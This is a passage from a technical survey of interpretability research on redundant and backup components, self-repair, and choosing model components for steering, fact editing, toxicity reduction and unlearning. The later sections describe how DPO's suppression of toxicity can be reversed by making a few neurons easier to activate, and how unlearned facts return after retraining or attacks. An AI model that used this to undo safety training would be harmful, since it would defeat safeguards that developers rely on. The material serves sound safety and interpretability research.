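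Features chosen only for their informativeness steered the model in every case, but no ranking was best throughout. Mutual information gave the largest improvement for sentiment in Llama and the smallest in Gemma.

Two differences may explain why selecting features by activity worked here. Liu and colleagues compared wanted with unwanted outputs, so their scores reflect the model's output, whereas the usual method is based on which input words activate a feature. They also combined many features, weighted by their average activity. The result resembles a mean difference with the least relevant features left out, so one useless feature has less effect than it would alone.

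Within the top group, however, a feature's rank was a poor guide to how well it steered. Success rose quickly as Liu and colleagues added features, but then levelled off or fell as they went up to 1,500. They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. In 32 attempts, some of these new sets steered better than the original top 100. A few could have done so by luck, which weakens this evidence. If ranks 51–100 were no better than ranks 101–150, about half the attempts would beat the original.

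Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these features score high and others low, though they may steer equally well. To recover the low-scoring ones, the researchers replaced part of each top group with lower-ranked features whose writing directions were similar to the top features'. This improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, usually by one or two percentage points.

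## Redundant and backup components

When an autoencoder splits one concept among several similar features, removing one of them may change little, because the others still carry the concept. Similarly, when an attention head or neuron is removed, others can make up for its loss. A researcher who removes components one at a time may conclude that none of them matters, even though removing them all at once would destroy the behaviour.

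One component can compensate for the loss of another in two ways. Duplicates carry the same information at the same time. A backup component changes what it does only after the primary component is removed.

Two small networks show the difference between redundant and backup components. In both, Y is a fair coin toss, written as +1 or −1, and the network outputs the sign of A + B, or a sign chosen at random if the sum is 0. In the first network, A and B both copy Y. In the second, A copies Y, while B copies Y only if A is 0 and otherwise stays at 0. Removing a unit means setting it to 0, which is also its average.

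| Unit | Information about Y | Accuracy without it | Accuracy without it or the other unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either duplicate | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| Primary unit (A in the second network) | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| Idle backup (B in the second network) | 0 bits | 100% | 50% |

Single ablation misses all of these units. Information scores rank both duplicates as high as possible but miss the idle backup, because its activity never varies in the intact network. Only joint removal reveals it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly idle backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, gradient and single-ablation effect, so scores based on these quantities can also miss the backup.

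A finer measure of the output detects the removal of a duplicate, but not the removal of a primary unit that has a backup. Removing one duplicate changes the sum from 2 to 1 (or from −2 to −1), although the answer stays right. Removing the primary unit leaves the sum unchanged because the backup replaces it exactly.

The result also depends on the replacement value. In the second network, A looks dispensable under zero ablation but essential under resample ablation, which replaces A with its value on a random input. The resampled value is still +1 or −1, so B stays at 0 and accuracy falls to 50%.

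### Two heads that compensate

Backups in real models are usually partial. Suppose head 1 adds 3 to the correct answer's logit margin, and head 2, in a later layer, normally adds 1 but adds 3.5 when head 1 is removed.

| Heads present | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | – |
| Head 2 only | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Head 1 only | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 4 |

Head 1 is three times as important as head 2 when measured by direct effect, but only half as important when measured by single ablation. The losses from removing each head alone add up to only 1.5, while removing both causes a loss of 4.

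Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the whole 4 between the heads. One imagines adding the heads to the network in every possible order, notes how much each raises the margin when it arrives, and takes the average:

| Order | Head 1 adds | Head 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, then head 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Head 2, then head 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.75 | 2.25 |

Head 2 gets the higher Shapley value, although it contributes only a third as much as head 1 in the normal network, because half of its score is based on a network without head 1. An idle backup that could completely replace its primary would get the same Shapley value as the primary. Shapley values are therefore useful for identifying which components could support a behaviour, but not which ones are producing it now.

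Ablating several components together takes a lot of compute if many combinations must be tested. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form $2^{144}$ possible sets. Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2020, averages a component's effect over many sets.

The joint loss exceeds the sum of the single losses by 2.5, so the loss from removing either head is 2.5 larger when the other is already gone. This shows that the heads compensate for each other, but because the increase is the same for both, it doesn't show which one is the backup. Their outputs indicate that it is head 2, which writes more after head 1 is removed, whereas head 1 writes the same with or without head 2.

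### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found backup heads by accident while tracing how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Three "name mover" heads attend to the correct name from the end of the sentence and raise its logit. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%.

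They then searched again for heads with a direct effect on the answer, found some that had not stood out before, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like weak name movers. Two attended to both names equally, one attended more to the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. So these heads were already active, and a probe might have found information about the names in them.

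Gong and colleagues later measured how much the backups compensate for the name movers. In their version of the experiment, removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. To check that the backups' increased contribution mattered, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their normal output. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of the increase in the backups' contribution, so other components presumably made up some of the difference.

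Gong and colleagues also propose a way to find backups. For each head, they measure how much ablating it changes the output, first in the intact model and then with the name movers removed, and rank the heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 60% when they ranked heads by single ablation and 67% with the best score computed on the intact model.

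The 94% is less impressive because Wang and colleagues had picked out the backups by their direct effect after the same removal. The method also depends on removing the right heads, so the researcher has to know the primary heads already. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The method was weaker on other tasks, where its ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

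Backups make it hard to know when an explanation is complete. Wang and colleagues' final circuit had 26 heads, including the backups, and reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Removing random sets of heads had similar effects on the circuit and the full model. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The model could therefore still draw on components outside the circuit.

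Some behaviours seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the circuit it had identified for the concept of animacy, then searching the rest of the model again and finding no strong replacement. The paper notes that the search could have missed a larger, more spread-out backup.

### Self-repair in larger models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of swapping in the layer's output from other prompts. The total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts, even though replacing a layer's output should also disrupt later layers that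 depend on it and so make the total effect larger.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports two reasons why ablating an attention layer can change a model's output less than the layer's usual contribution would suggest. First, a later attention layer contributes more to the answer after the ablation, which the paper calls the "Hydra effect". Second, late feed-forward layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lower it less when the ablated layer no longer raises it.

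Together, the two restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation, and nearly all the compensation came from the feed-forward layers.

The usual name for these effects, "self-repair", is therefore misleading for some of them. If a later component normally cancels part of what an earlier one adds, removing the earlier one changes the output by less than its direct effect, because the later component no longer has that signal to cancel. A researcher would record the difference as repair, even though no component has taken over the earlier one's function.

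Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs with single heads and ordinary text. They used several families of models, including Pythia, and up to a million tokens of the kind of text that Pythia had learned from. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text and computed

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

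where the logit is that of the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they had the largest direct effect. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied widely between tokens. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a useful head improved the prediction. For some heads, direct effect and ablation effect had no clear correlation. An average such as McGrath and colleagues' 70% is therefore a poor guide to what will happen on a particular input.

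### The part due to normalisation

Some of the repair that Rushing and Nanda measured involved no other head or neuron. Before a model computes its logits, a step called layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If the size after removal is $S'$, and nothing else reacts,

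$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss. This does little to protect the model's answer, because it also enlarges the logits of competing tokens in about the same proportion.

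Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They later describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if a head's direct effect is 0.5 and self-repair restores 0.3, of which normalisation supplies 0.15, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair. They had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the raw values were so extreme, and they treat the result as a rough indication.

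Normalisation accounts for less of the compensation in other experiments. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed in GPT-2 small, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation. They swapped a signal for its opposite instead of removing it, and a swap does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

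### Learned behaviour or artefact

Compensation is puzzling because nobody removes a model's heads in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned it from dropout, which trains a network to work without some of its parts. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this, since Chinchilla 7B also compensates and was trained without dropout. Their result shows that compensation can arise without dropout, but dropout may still have played a role in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would have the same effect as dropout.

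Alternatively, compensation may be a side effect of ablation, which can produce activity unlike any that occurs naturally. Rushing and Nanda say they assumed self-repair was purposeful until they found the effect of normalisation. They warn that other cases may be equally uninteresting.

They also describe a third possibility, iterative inference. Several heads may be able to do the same job, each doing it only if no earlier head has left a signal that it is done. If a researcher removes the first head, the next one does the job instead. No head would then exist specifically for repair. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers move names in ordinary text, and start doing so on the name task when given the activity that the name movers normally read. But they note that some basic heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

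Two studies from 2026 looked for compensation in models that were running normally. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had just written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. OLMo 7B learned this pattern during training. It was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%.

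When Patrawala and colleagues changed how strongly one layer contributed, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Removing a layer would also remove the next layer's correction, which a researcher would record as self-repair. This cannot explain the backup name movers in GPT-2, however, because GPT-2 was one of the two model families that did not show the pattern.

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether compensating components switch on after an ablation or respond in proportion throughout. Deletion alone cannot show this. In the two-head example, head 2 might add 1 until head 1 is almost gone and then jump to 3.5. Or it might always add

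$$3.5 - \tfrac{2.5}{3} \times (\text{head 1's contribution})$$

Both rules give 1 with head 1 intact and 3.5 without it. If a researcher reduces head 1's contribution by half, to 1.5, the first rule still gives 1, but the second gives 2.25.

Ahmad and colleagues made intermediate changes of this kind in four language models that were judging statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons' activity in steps from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement, and measured the contribution of 81 later directions at each step. The contribution changed reliably in proportion to the step for 68 directions, and for 52 of those it changed in the opposite direction to the main neurons. For example, one neuron in Gemma normally worked against the right answer, with a contribution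 of −2.1, but its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the main neurons' signal.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to three of the steps, and these predicted two further steps well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the name movers. They conclude that the apparent repair is the release of opposition that was already present.

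This explanation fits McGrath and colleagues' straight-line relation, and Gong and colleagues also saw the backups' contribution grow gradually as they removed more of the name movers. But these trends are averages over many prompts, and an average could still look like a line if a component switched on abruptly at a different step for each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions because those directions write words such as "true" and "wrong" to the output, so 52 out of 68 may not be typical of other components.

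These studies suggest that much of the compensation is learned, but not as protection against damage. Components respond to the output of earlier ones, so ablating one changes the input to those that follow. The amount of compensation observed still depends on the ablation method, especially through its effect on normalisation.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition describes overlap between components using recordings alone. It divides the information that two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, carry about a target $Y$ into four parts:

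- redundant information $R$, which either source provides alone
- unique information $U_1$, which only $X_1$ provides
- unique information $U_2$, which only $X_2$ provides
- synergistic information $S$, which only the two together provide

These parts have to satisfy

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

Two units that each copy a coin toss carry 1 bit of redundant information about it, and no unique or synergistic information. In the xor network, neither unit alone reveals the toss, but together they carry 1 bit of synergistic information about it.

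Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so one part needs a separate definition. A common choice is to set $R$ to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$, but this can give strange results. Suppose the sources are two unrelated coin tosses and the target is the pair of results. Each source provides 1 bit, so the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. It would be more natural to give each toss 1 bit of unique information, since the tosses have nothing in common.

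In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) accept that no definition is best for every purpose and that some of the properties people want are incompatible. They also note that the number of parts grows so fast that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources.

Riedl and Rosas argue that redundancy makes a system robust, while synergy makes it fragile, because losing one source destroys everything that depended on the combination. This is plausible if the network uses the information. But if the output uses only one of two duplicates, removing that one cuts accuracy to 50%, even though their information is fully redundant. Conversely, in recordings of the network with the idle backup, all the information is unique to the primary unit, which suggests that the network is fragile, but it still works after the primary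 unit is removed.

### Ablating synergistic heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction about fragility on models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families. They had each model write 100-token answers to prompts ranging from grammar corrections to short stories, and recorded the size of every attention head's output at each token. (In DeepSeek they used experts, alternative feed-forward blocks, instead of heads.) For every pair of heads, they estimated how much redundant and synergistic information the pair's current activity carried about its activity at the next token. They ranked each head by how far synergy outweighed redundancy in its pairs.

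The most synergistic heads were mainly in the middle layers and the most redundant ones in the early and late layers. In Pythia-1B, this pattern emerged gradually during training.

Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding random noise to a quarter of the heads lowered accuracy on mathematics problems most when those heads were the most synergistic and least when they were the most redundant. In a separate experiment on a small mathematics model, reinforcement learning worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated the redundant half or a random half. Ordinary training on worked solutions showed no such difference.

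So a score based only on recordings identified influential heads in several current model families, which selectivity scores have often failed to do. It is less clear that synergy is the reason, because the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, where damage may hurt mathematics more than damage elsewhere, regardless of the heads' synergy. As with the neurons that Amjad and colleagues ranked across layers, comparing heads within each layer would help to separate the effect of synergy from that of layer.

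The score also isn't tied to any particular task. It measures how well heads predict their own later activity, using a single number for the size of each head's output. It might help find heads that matter in general, but it cannot show which ones matter for a specific task such as refusing a request.

### Choosing several components together

When components interact, the best group to change may not consist of the components with the largest individual effects. Suppose a third head joins the two-head example and adds 1.2, whatever the others do. Removing heads 1, 2 and 3 individually lowers the total by 0.5, 1 and 1.2 respectively. A researcher who used these effects to find the most damaging pair would choose heads 2 and 3. Removing them lowers the total by 2.2, but removing heads 1 and 2 lowers it by 4.

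A greedy search, which picks one head at a time and takes earlier picks into account, makes the same mistake. It picks head 3 first and then head 2, because head 2 then adds more damage than head 1. Trying every pair would work here, but the number of possible groups soon becomes too large to test.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, turn the choice into a problem that gradient descent can handle. They run the model on a prompt and on an altered version, such as one with "he" instead of "she". Each component $i$ gets a dial $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its activity $h_i$ in the current run with its activity $h_i'$ from the altered prompt:

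$$\bar{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\,h_i + m_i\,h_i'$$

The search gives each component a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values at once to change the output as much as possible. A growing penalty pushes each value to 0 or 1 and reduces the number of selected components until the group is small enough. Because many values can be between 0 and 1 at the same time, the search can find components that matter only together.

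They tested this on gender bias, measured by how far the change shifts the model's relative preference for a continuation that goes against a stereotype. A score of 0.2 means that the ratio between the two continuations' probabilities rose by 20%. In two versions of GPT-2 and in Llama-3.2-1B, the groups of attention heads scored as follows:

| Model and test | Share of heads changed | Largest single effects | Greedy search | Joint search |
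|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 10% | 0.191 | 0.208 | 0.203 |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 40% | 0.205 | 0.237 | 0.233 |
| GPT-2 XL, WinoBias | 10% | 0.523 | Not reported | 0.546 |
| GPT-2 XL, WinoBias | 40% | 0.539 | Not reported | 0.576 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoBias | 10% | 0.279 | Not reported | 0.752 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoBias | 40% | 0.415 | Not reported | 2.747 |

In GPT-2, choosing heads by their single effects worked nearly as well as choosing them jointly, so interactions between heads mattered little for this purpose. In Llama, joint search did far better in three of the four WinoBias and WinoGender comparisons at these two group sizes. The exception was WinoGender at 10%, where the heads with the largest single effects scored 0.450 and the joint search scored 0.366. When the group chosen by single effects grew to 40%, its score fell to 0.366, so some of the added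 heads counteracted the others.

The methods also chose different heads. In GPT-2 small, the joint search's group had an overlap of 0.64 with the greedy search's group and 0.44 with the group chosen by single effects, where 1 means identical groups. On GPT-2 medium, the joint search took under two minutes on WinoGender, while the greedy search took almost six hours.

Joint search may not find the best group, because gradient descent can settle on a local optimum. The result also depends on what counts as one component. When Yan and colleagues let the search select from both heads and individual neurons, it selected almost only neurons, which far outnumber the heads and had a stronger combined effect. They had to treat all the neurons in a layer as one component to get useful combinations of heads and neurons.

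## Choosing components to edit unsafe behaviour

A developer who wants a model to stop writing toxic text, or to lose its knowledge of a dangerous subject, needs to find components where an edit changes that behaviour on all kinds of prompts. The edit should leave the model's other abilities intact, and neither later components nor further training should undo it.

Neither informativeness nor causal importance guarantees that a component is a good place to edit. The ignored copy in the first small network was as informative as a unit can be, but editing it would do nothing. The primary unit with an idle backup was just as informative, but the backup would take over if it were removed. Editing a component with a large causal influence will change the output, but may also change it on many other tasks. Ablation may not predict the effect of an edit, because it shows what the model loses without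 the component's current activity, while an edit often makes the component produce a new output.

### Causal tracing and ROME

The best-known research on whether localisation helps editing is about facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", but usually loses the answer when the researchers add noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". They then restore the original activity at one token position and layer. The effect of that activity is

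$$P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 statements, noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the effect at that token. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject while processing its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

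To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact by changing one feed-forward layer. The layer's output matrix $W$ turns a pattern of neuron activity $k$, the "key", into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME takes the average key $k_*$ for "Space Needle" and uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces $W$ with

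$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary over ordinary text. For the key $k_*$, the fraction cancels and the new output is exactly $v_*$. For another key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. ROME can therefore change what the model says about the Space Needle with little effect on other subjects.

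### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, because average tracing effects point to the early and middle layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit that fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that many seemed to be in other places, such as layers 1–3 or 16–20. They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine different layers, and computed

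$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}$$

The score is 1 if the edited model is certain of the new answer. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), but at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

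These figures overstate the failure, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Scores hardly differed among the other layers, so there was little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much that tracing could have explained. Adding the tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most useful when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, which is almost the same task as tracing.

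Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing finds where existing information travels through the model, while an edit inserts new information that can override what other layers have written. Suppose layer 5 adds 6 to the logit for "Seattle" and layer 15 adds nothing. Tracing would attribute the answer entirely to layer 5, but a researcher could make the model answer "Paris" by changing layer 15 so that it adds 10 to the logit for "Paris".

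This explanation fits an earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact. If so, ROME should work at several layers, regardless of which one holds the original fact. Tracing did help with choosing a token, because it pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Causal tracing is an intervention, so in this case measured influence, not just informativeness, failed to identify the best place to edit. Hase and colleagues got similar results when they located facts by setting activity to zero. They tested short factual prompts in two models with at most 6 billion parameters, and scored edits by the models' answers to the original prompt, paraphrases and related prompts. They did not test whether the old fact would come back after further training.

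### Editing random attention heads

If an edit can succeed in a layer that appears unimportant in tracing, its success is weak evidence that the researcher found the right place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests this on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads. It starts from inference-time intervention, an existing method that trains a truth probe on each head, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and pushes their activity from the average for false answers towards the average for true ones.

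Pushing the heads selected by the probes made answers more truthful while keeping them informative, but pushing 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. The comparison was unfair to the random heads because the method uses the same recordings to choose the heads and to compute the push. If a head's activity barely separates true from false answers, its estimated direction will be mostly noise.

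Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained a small change to the model that raised the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones:

$$\mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} + (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{o})\,W\mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the residual stream after the layer, $\mathbf{o}$ contains the outputs of all the heads in that layer, and $W$ writes them to the residual stream. The edit adds the trained vector $\mathbf{b}$ to the selected heads, and $\mathbf{a}$ controls how strongly. Editing 16 heads selected by probes worked about as well as the same kind of training applied to every head, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as the full training, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

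The result for single heads largely explains the one for groups of 16. If 5 in 24 heads are sufficient alone, a random group of 16 has about a 98% chance of containing at least one. Location still matters somewhat, because the other 19 heads did not do as well, but probe accuracy did not predict which heads would be sufficient.

The single-head edits could also depend on other heads. Wang and Veitch restricted $\mathbf{b}$ to the selected heads, but $\mathbf{a}$ could still read every head in the layer. An edit could therefore take information about truth from an informative head and write its correction through an uninformative one. Testing whether the selected head is sufficient alone would require restricting $\mathbf{a}$ as well.

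Even so, the experiment supports Wang and Veitch's main conclusion. A successful edit shows that one can control a behaviour from a certain place, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour there. Someone who only wants more truthful answers benefits from having several places that work. The selected heads had a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities of fixed answers and not by what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might matter more for what the model "knows", though they don't consider this rigorous evidence.

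### Toxic neurons

Researchers have also used probes to look for the source of toxic text. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on the last layer of GPT-2 medium to recognise toxic comments, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 feed-forward neurons whose output patterns were closest to the probe's direction. This method considers what a neuron writes when active but ignores whether it is active on toxic text, so it is not a pure measure of informativeness.

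Subtracting one of these output patterns from the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's responses to provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely, lowered it to 0.208.

DPO hardly changed the weights of the toxic neurons. Its many small changes throughout the model together moved the residual stream away from the patterns that activate these neurons. Lee and colleagues could restore the original level of toxicity by making a few of the neurons easier to activate, so the training had not removed the model's ability to produce toxic text.

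This might suggest that DPO works mainly by turning down a few toxic neurons, which an editor could do directly. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In each model before DPO, they set the 256 neurons closest to the probe direction to their average activations after DPO. They then did the same with four much larger groups, which together contained every feed-forward neuron whose contribution to the probe direction fell during DPO.

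| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's reduction | Four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for only a small part of DPO's effect, especially in Llama and Gemma. An earlier version of the study, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, put their share at 31.8%, but that figure measured contributions to the probe direction, not the toxicity of the text.

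The probe found unusually influential neurons, but too few to explain most of the reduction. In Mistral, the four groups contained about 238,000 neurons, roughly half of the model's feed-forward neurons. The 256 toxic neurons are about 0.1% of that number but produced 16.5% of the reduction. It is unsurprising that the four groups beat DPO in two models, because they leave out all the neurons that DPO moved in the wrong direction.

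Probes were more useful for editing many neurons at once. Yang and colleagues slightly adjusted the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe, lowering activity that promoted toxicity and raising activity that opposed it. This required no preference training and matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models. However, it lowered a measure of overlap between the models' text and real Wikipedia continuations by 0.010–0.029, from original values of 0.19–0.23, while DPO changed that measure by at most 0.004.

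The experiments show how much of DPO's effect passes through the toxic neurons, but not how much toxicity would fall if a developer removed those neurons completely. Removing them is a larger change than setting their activations to their post-DPO averages.

### Removing knowledge so that it stays removed

Developers face a similar problem with "unlearning", which trains a model to stop giving certain answers. The model may still contain the information and output it when someone asks in another way. Some methods train only the layers, weights or neurons that seem important for the unwanted knowledge, as *SIMU* (2025) describes.

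In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether the choice of components to edit affects how well the removal lasts. In their account, a model recalls a fact in two stages. Some feed-forward layers look up the fact and add it to the residual stream, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing measures effects on the answer, so they expected it to favour the extraction components, and edits there to leave the fact itself in place.

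They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by training the models to name the wrong sport for a set of athletes. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes at every layer to predict the athlete's sport and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. The layers with the highest accuracy could have been later ones, where the information is still present but the model is no longer adding it. They then trained only the selected components on the false answers, along with other facts and ordinary text to limit side effects.

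Edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, beating the other methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer. They were also harder to undo when Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes in early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly after the tracing-based edits.

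Guo and colleagues present this as an answer to Hase and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. There are more places where an edit can change the answer to a particular prompt than places where it can remove the fact. In the earlier example, changing layer 15 makes the model answer "Paris" while layer 5 still writes "Seattle". The model might use that signal to answer a multiple-choice question that doesn't trigger the edit, and retraining would only have to undo the change at layer 15.

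The evidence for lasting removal is narrower than the evidence for multiple-choice questions. The 63% and 20% figures come from one task, because retraining on the others was either too easy or too hard to show a difference between the methods. For instance, the choice of components made little difference when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player.

Interventions can also identify where to edit. A second dataset had too many possible answers for the probes, so Guo and colleagues used path patching to find the feed-forward layers that affected the answer through the extraction components. Editing these lookup layers again gave the most robust results. For both datasets, they looked for the step that produced the information, which a component's total effect on the answer does not reveal.

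Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so checking one localisation method against another shows only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem by choosing the location in advance. The researchers continued training models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could update only a random 5% of most of the model's weights, with no overlap between groups. They then tested whether unlearning methods could remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

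Leading methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they changed many of the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple method the correct locations, it removed the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks. This is the strongest evidence that localisation would help if it were accurate, but no current method tested could find those locations. A model trained normally may also spread a fact over weights that serve many other purposes, in which case even perfect localisation might not allow such clean removal.

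### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

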